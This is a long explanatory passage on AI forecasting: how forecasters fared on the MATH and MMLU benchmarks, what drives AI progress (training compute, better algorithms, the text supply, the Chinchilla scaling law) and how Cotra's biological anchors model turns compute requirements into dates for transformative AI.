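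He also estimated the chance that nobody would make any progress. Since the start of 2019, researchers had published six language models that set records on a wide range of tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at this rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He expected about 1.1 papers a year devoted to mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two kinds of paper appeared independently, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He raised this to 12%, because a year without one kind would probably be more likely to lack the other, and because the makers of a new language model might not test it on MATH.

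Together these arguments gave him a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. His final distribution had its 10th percentile at 55% and its 90th at 90%. The Hypermind median at the time was 64.1%.

The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. OpenAI achieved it by training GPT-4 further on correct step-by-step solutions that the model had written.

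Steinhardt's total was close, but some of the parts were wrong. He had hoped for the largest gain from a better method than majority vote, but this contributed nothing to the official record. OpenAI found such a method, which added about 10 points, but the score did not count because the team had used training data that the rules excluded. The larger model made up some of the difference by contributing more than he expected. He had also forgotten that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less specialized training in mathematics. His later breakdown is uncertain because OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4.

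His method for MMLU was simpler. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57, so a model that combined the two models' strengths would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. Other improvements might bring the score to about 79%. He also extended the past trend at three quarters of its speed, starting from 74.2% instead of the actual record, and got 85%.

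His final median forecast was 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was the 66th percentile of his forecast. Starting the trend from the actual record would have given only 78%, so his assumption that someone would soon combine the two models' strengths brought him closer to the result.

### Which forecasters did best?

In August 2023 Steinhardt ranked the groups that had forecast MATH and MMLU scores the year before. He placed Metaculus first and himself about level with it, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

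Hypermind came last because of MMLU. Its median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although combining Chinchilla's and Minerva's strengths would already have given 74.2%. Google's Flan-PaLM passed the median forecast in October 2022 with 75.2%, and GPT-4's 86.4% was far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters had thought plausible. On MATH, Steinhardt judged that Hypermind had done better than Metaculus because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

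One entrant suggested that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI, and that the site may have lowered their estimates by displaying current scores. He had not answered the MMLU question because he learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

In 2023, Steinhardt compared the XPT's 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus, because the XPT's questions were about 2024 and 2030 and could not yet be scored. Metaculus users, who had an extra year of information, gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. They gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would be above the AI experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU. If the XPT forecasts had been reasonable, all four chances should have been closer to 5%.

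The superforecasters' first forecasts on MATH had been much worse. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had already reached. They had apparently not taken Minerva into account, and raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

This ranking is weak evidence about each group's skill. It covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt judged a comparison he had taken part in. A forecaster whose distributions were far too wide would also have had both results near the middle of them.

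*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Steinhardt's results as showing that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. But no group of researchers had recorded forecasts in the first year for comparison. Steinhardt explains the apparent improvement by saying that the researchers who had seemed too pessimistic in 2021 were talking informally, while those in 2022 were writing down numbers with a small reward for accuracy. People who volunteer to make forecasts may also be better at it than their colleagues.

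### The 2024 and 2025 targets

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which used the same rules as the Hypermind contest, was still awaiting final resolution in October 2025. Another Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Because a record can't fall, that score is a minimum for June 2025. The table compares these results with the 2021 forecasts from Hypermind and the Metaculus medians from July 2022.

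| MATH score on 30 June | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The 2024 result depends partly on whether models may write and run programs. In August 2023 researchers reported a score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could do so. Some readers of Steinhardt's post thought this score should count, while one objected that a program can try a thousand possible answers until one works. Whether or not it counts, the 2021 Hypermind forecasts were far too low for every year.

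Metaculus users' forecasts were much more accurate after Minerva. They were about four points too high for 2023 and at least seven points too low for 2025. A seven-point error matters more near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 88% fails more than twice as many problems as one that scores 94.8%.

### How accurate the XPT was on near-term questions

The XPT asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups of only experts or only superforecasters and revised their answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, each group of superforecasters was then merged with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*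 reports that the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the probabilities each group gave with actual outcomes in AI. Besides MATH and MMLU, the questions covered QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

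| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the XPT's experts and its superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. This supports Steinhardt's provisional ranking of the experts above the superforecasters. However, the sample is small, and all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so a group that underestimated this improvement would probably do badly on all of them.

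The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute looked at all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly the same accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

Climate technology is part of the reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

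Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate in climate technology, where progress was slow. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or experts may tend to expect more from the technologies they study. The results fit either explanation, so they are not a strong reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts on every question about AI.

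By the end of the tournament, the experts' forecasts were not always higher than the superforecasters'. The experts initially predicted a much higher cost for the most expensive AI training run in 2030. After discussion they lowered their forecast considerably, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little, and both groups ended between about $100 million and $180 million. Some participants argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that better algorithms would offset the growth of models. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts were far too low and that she expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

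### Why simple rules did so well

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule, but they did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

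Many of the 38 questions suited such rules, because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The rules suited MATH poorly. Before Minerva, there was hardly any trend to extend. After Minerva, a forecaster who expected no change would have predicted 50.3% for the end of 2024, when the record was 94.8%. A straight line from the 6.9% of March 2021 through Minerva's score would have passed the maximum score of 100% around the start of 2024.

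Steinhardt's forecast worked better because he used the trend but estimated how much it would slow down. The task had also become easier. In 2021 forecasters had to predict when researchers would find methods that made a large difference. A year later those methods existed, and he had to estimate how much they would improve with another year of work. Metaculus users also did well over that year, but their forecasts for 2025 were too low. XPT participants, who were also forecasting more than two years ahead, gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached.

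The institute found no significant correlation between XPT participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the early results don't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In 2030 the institute will be able to score questions closer to AGI itself, such as whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

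## Extrapolating compute and scaling laws

Individual XPT participants did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. In 2022 several researchers applied the same rule to AI's inputs (compute, algorithms and data) because these had grown more steadily than test scores. Predicting AI's abilities from these inputs proved much harder than extrapolating the growth of the inputs.

### Training compute

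*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiled training-compute figures for 123 milestone systems built since 1952. It found that compute had grown exponentially, but at different rates in different periods.

| Systems | Doubling time | Range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months | 4.3× |
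| Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months | 2.3× |

The large-scale group contains only 16 models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. Big companies trained them with far more compute than was usual at the time. Sevilla and colleagues chose the models by judgment, then checked the choice with a statistical threshold. They warned that the group's slower growth in compute might be noise, and found no slowdown when they looked only at record-setting models.

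The choice between these two trends greatly affects a forecast. Over five years, compute grows about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, but only about 70-fold if it doubles every 9.9 months. Earlier estimates differed even more. One group found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 using 15 systems, and another found more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

The faster trend has held up better. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled about every six months. The 2022 fit put large models at about 8 × 10²³ operations at the start of 2022. Doubling every ten months from there gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, while doubling every six months gives about 1.0 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that month, is about 5 × 10²⁶, above both. Companies now publish few training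 details, so outsiders have to estimate such figures.

### Better algorithms

Researchers also learn to reach the same score with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) measured this on ImageNet, a test of recognizing what a photograph shows. It fitted a model in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year, and attributed the effect of the year to better algorithms. It estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

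If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months, the effect is like multiplying compute by 2.5 each year. If training compute also grows 4.3-fold a year, "effective compute" grows about elevenfold a year. The confidence interval for the halving time allows annual growth from sixfold to 34-fold.

Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is difficult because they interact. How much each seems to contribute depends on which is improved first. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the contributions over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. They credited 41% of the improvement between AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom, and BiT-L, a later model, to algorithms, 47% to compute and 12% to data. For the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, another later model, they credited 71% to algorithms.

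A simpler method is to pick a score that an old model reached and see how much compute newer models need to match it. Two OpenAI researchers had done this with AlexNet's score and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that such estimates can vary about tenfold depending on the score chosen. An old model might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes newer algorithms look enormously better.

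In 2024 Epoch AI and its co-authors found a similar rate for language models, estimating that compute requirements had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. But Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the gains came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, such as the move to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow measured progress in algorithms.

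### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of language models' training sets with the supply of text written by people. The first version, from autumn 2022, predicted that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and news, before 2026, and that lower-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

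A revision in June 2024 replaced these dates with a single forecast for all public text, which ranged from 2026 to 2032 with a median of 2028. The supply estimate started with about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number had a median of 510 trillion. Developers can use only 10% to 40% of this without hurting performance much, but they can train on the same text several times. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective supply of about 400 trillion tokens.

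The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. The whole supply is 40 times as large, so training sets growing at that rate would use all of it in a little over four years.

The first forecast for high-quality text was too pessimistic. It assumed a sharp division between good and bad sources, but researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections. In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by other AI models. The revised forecast is harder to judge because its range only begins in late 2026. It also assumes that developers will keep increasing their use of human text at the old rate, but they may not if models can learn as much from other data.

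### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law predicts a model's error from these inputs. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss is its average log score, −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their losses:

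L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, since no model can predict every word a person will write. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

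DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would make better use of this compute budget. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The same approximation gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla, so the two budgets were nearly equal.

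| Part of the predicted loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| From limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| From limited text (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training text added nearly five times as much to its prediction error as its limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size increased the error slightly, but its additional text reduced it by much more. The net improvement raised the typical probability given to the correct token only from 13.6% to 14.4%, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

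Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times larger. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, and a slight curve in their results suggested that the best models might be even smaller than they recommended.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that DeepMind's published formula fitted them badly. One reason was that DeepMind's researchers had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13% for a typical training set. The other was that their fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. Stopping early also produced a confidence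 interval so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage is less than half what the original formula gave. But the correction supports DeepMind's practical advice. The original formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, which matches Chinchilla's training and the team's two other methods.

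That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. The number of parameters has therefore become a poor guide to how capable a model is.

The corrected formula also implies quickly diminishing returns. If a developer increases model size and training text in the best proportion, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 49 times as much compute. For Chinchilla, that would lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.90. If compute doubles every six months, developers will have enough after slightly less than three years, and if it doubles every ten months, after almost five. The formula doesn't predict what the better model can do, which determines whether so small a change in loss is worth the money.

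### Why loss does not reveal abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) described this problem a month before the Chinchilla paper. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, while loss fell smoothly over the same range of sizes. The paper compared this to weather, in which a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. Performance on one task can change abruptly while the average loss barely changes, because each task has so little effect on the average.

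Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

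Another of their examples shows how such jumps can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design but used about eight times as much training compute, later performed well above chance.

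Some of these jumps may come from the scoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an addition problem has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 30% of the time. It gets the whole answer right 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 53% and then to 95%, its score for whole answers rises to 8% and then to 81%. These whole-answer scores are close to GPT-3's, even though the accuracy per digit improves gradually.

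Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Quanta Magazine reports that when they gave partial credit for addition problems, the models improved gradually and predictably. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. They confirmed that loss on six tasks improved even while scores stayed near chance, but pointed out that scores also jump on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer in which small errors could build up.

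Later experiments suggest that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU using the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still began to improve only after loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many training runs and found that results on some tasks formed two separate clusters, even with a continuous measure. Two runs of the same size could therefore have very different abilities by chance.

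The metric argument also faces a practical objection in forecasting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people usually care about the abrupt measure, such as whether a program works, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump. A sum with three of its four digits correct is of little use. These jumps also became evidence in the dispute over whether AI progress as a whole would be sudden.

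### Attempts to predict task scores

OpenAI made a real forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted the model's loss and its success rate on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI chose which predictions to report, and the programming forecast left out the hardest problems.

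Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often such forecasts would work. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling and checked whether performance followed a simple curve as loss fell. It did for only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped.

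Small changes in method could also reverse a result. In one comparison, changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models. Performance on a test of common-sense questions scaled smoothly in one research group's experiments but irregularly in those of another group, which offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used fairly small models and other people's data, so their 39% is not a general success rate, and they say better techniques might overcome the difficulties. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, also found that ordinary choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers do not report the details needed to check them.

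Newer methods are more accurate under favorable conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute instead of first predicting an intermediate measure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to continue a model's accuracy curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. The network is given the earlier part of each curve, however, which is much easier than predicting the accuracy of a model whose training has not begun. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, calls the results mixed but also reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same. Developers change their data often, so long-range forecasters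 can seldom rely on this.

All these methods predict scores on existing tests. Someone forecasting general AI also has to know which abilities it requires and whether any test measures them.

### Would scaling be enough?

In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether larger versions of existing systems would eventually become generally intelligent. Supporters had three main reasons to think so. First, loss had fallen predictably over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of stopping. Second, predicting text very well seemed to require understanding what the text is about, since a model cannot reliably complete a proof or a detective story without following the reasoning. Third, computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject.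 In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the remaining task was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient.

The psychologist Gary Marcus took the opposite view in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities and could fail, just as the steady improvement of computer chips could. He also objected that they measure how well models predict words rather than whether the models understand them. Larger models still invented facts and made elementary errors in reasoning, so he wanted to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

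The Chinchilla results, published a few weeks later, partly supported him. Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while Gopher scored 29.5%, so better training on ordinary text did make a model more truthful. But although Chinchilla had a lower loss, its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a different criticism in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He considered scale necessary but not sufficient. He argued that language models work well because text consists of a limited set of tokens, and that the same approach is poorly suited to video, where the number of possible next images is practically unlimited. He also thought these models could reason only in very limited ways because they could not search among possible plans. He proposed instead a system that learns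 an abstract model of how the world works and uses it to predict the effects of its actions.

Marcus and LeCun both claimed that a type of system could never do certain things, and the only possible evidence against such a claim is a system that does them. Alexander, the blogger who graded the AI Impacts milestones, pointed out in June 2022 that newer models had already solved many of the problems on which Marcus had shown earlier models failing. Marcus replied that fixing particular examples does not remove the underlying weakness, since new examples of the same type are easy to find. This is reasonable, but if the failures become rare enough, the weakness stops mattering for most purposes.

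Few specialists held the strongest version of the scaling view. In their survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could become available this century, would solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. Respondents had greatly overestimated the view's popularity, guessing that 47% of their colleagues would agree, perhaps because its supporters were so visible.

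The question was about language processing, so the 17% doesn't measure how many respondents expected scaling to produce AGI. More than half also agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI, but they could believe this and still think other steps were needed. Opinion seems to have stayed sceptical. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

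### The wagers

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against him and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Musk did not take the bet, but the list remains a clear public forecast.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
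| Watch a film and explain accurately what is happening, including the characters' motives | Google showed a model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film in 2024, but a company's demonstration does not establish reliability |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models can take in whole novels, and the dispute is now about how reliable their answers are |
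| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | No robot has publicly shown this |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert | In 2026 Anthropic described AI agents writing a compiler of about 100,000 lines, but an expert set up the project and the program had known faults |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | In 2025 the company Math, Inc. reported that its AI system had done this for a major theorem about prime numbers, using outlines written by mathematicians |

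Marcus has not lost this bet, which runs until 2029. The table shows clear progress on every task except cooking, but most of what remains is meeting requirements such as "reliably", "bug-free" and "arbitrary". A judge who reads these words strictly could reject a system that makes one mistake in a thousand, an error rate few human readers or programmers could match. The proof task is the easiest to judge, because software can verify the result.

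Alexander's bet was about a narrower weakness. In 2022 image generators often mixed up the parts of a complicated scene, for example by putting a hat on the wrong character. Marcus and others saw this as a sign that the systems did not understand how words combine. That June, Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that the problem would be solved by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. A system would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one attempt got every detail right for three of the five.

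He claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen's operators did not allow pictures of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He had also been generous in judging the details. He withdrew the claim after readers objected. In 2025 he again announced that he had won, because the image generator OpenAI added to GPT-4o that March could draw the scenes correctly.

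Alexander was right about the date, but the result is weaker evidence for his explanation that larger models would fix such errors. OpenAI's previous two generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, turned random noise into a picture step by step. The GPT-4o generator was part of a language model and produced images much as the model produced text. Because OpenAI had changed both the method and the size, the bet did not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

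### Reinforcement learning and tools

The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence since 2024. Developers now train their leading models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that isolates the effect by applying only reinforcement learning to a model that had finished its training on text. The model's single-attempt score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The number of parameters and the original training text stayed the same, so the Chinchilla formula gives no reason to expect a change.

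Many systems also search the web, run programs and check their own work. A model that calls a calculator can add three-digit numbers perfectly, whatever its loss. When such a system succeeds where GPT-3 failed, scale is part of the reason, but measuring its contribution requires testing the same model without the extra training and tools.

Supporters of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning is another way to use more compute, and that it works best on models that have already learned a lot from text. Sutton's argument was about general methods that benefit from computation, not just text prediction. Marcus can answer that running programs and checking proofs with software resembles the combination of neural networks and symbols he recommended. Both sides can claim the same systems as support because neither had defined precisely what would count as "existing methods".

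AI kept improving between 2022 and 2026, but not just because developers built larger copies of their 2022 models. The claim that scaling text prediction alone would produce general AI remains untested. It may stay that way, because companies competing to build the best system have little reason to leave out other methods that work.

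## The biological anchors model

Trends in compute show how much developers are likely to have, but not how much they need to build transformative AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the amount needed from biology, since evolution and the human brain have already produced general intelligence. By 2022, her model was the most influential explicit model of AI timelines.

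She defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model treats compute as the main bottleneck. The forecast therefore depends on how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone will be able to afford it.

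### How much compute would it take?

Cotra used six biological quantities, or anchors. The simplest is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. If machines could learn as efficiently as people, TAI would already have been almost affordable. Cotra considered such low figures unlikely, and her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸.

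The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms that exist in enormous numbers.

Three more anchors, which received most of the weight, assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. For these, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K P^α

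F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in one second (three or four words, for a reader). P is its number of parameters. K P^α is the number of learning episodes it needs, which grows with P at a rate taken from scaling laws. H, the "effective horizon", is the length of each episode in subjective seconds.

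She set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for less sophisticated designs. To derive P from F, she noted that existing networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and the quickest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

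Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, which is how long a model must run before it gets feedback on its performance. A model learning to write English gets feedback on every word, so its horizon can be about a second. For a model learning to run a company, feedback on a decision might take a year. Cotra thought that short-horizon training could automate a good deal of work, such as customer service calls. But TAI might also need abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting many years, and training for these could require very long horizons.

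Dividing Cotra's median compute by 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second shows that a model would need about 30 million years of experience with a short horizon and about 300 trillion years with a long one. To provide that much, developers would have to run the model much faster than human speed, with many copies learning at once.

The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as these networks but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is fewer than a billion. The idea is that the genome holds a compact description of how to build a brain that can learn.

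The table shows Cotra's median for each anchor and how far she expected better algorithms to reduce it.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
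| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra put a wide distribution around each median, so the estimates ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. She gave 65% of the weight to the three brain-sized networks, including 30% for the medium horizon. She gave another 25% to the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors combined, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were too low.

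### From compute to a date

Cotra expected that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations and the largest training run would cost $1 billion. After that, the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and would then grow with GDP at 3% a year.

The simplified calculation below shows how these projections produce a date, with the medium-horizon anchor as an example. It uses only her medians and assumes that American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and that algorithms improve steadily until they reach the limit in the table above.

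| Year | Operations per dollar | Largest training budget | Affordable compute | Required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $427 billion | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

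In 2025 the requirement is more than ten million times the compute anyone can afford, but affordable compute reaches it in about 2044. If spending doubled every 8.4 years instead of every two, that would happen in about 2056. The date is less sensitive to the requirement itself, so a model with such uncertain anchors can still produce a usable range of dates. Making the requirement ten times larger delays the date by about seven years, and making it ten times smaller brings the date forward by four or five.

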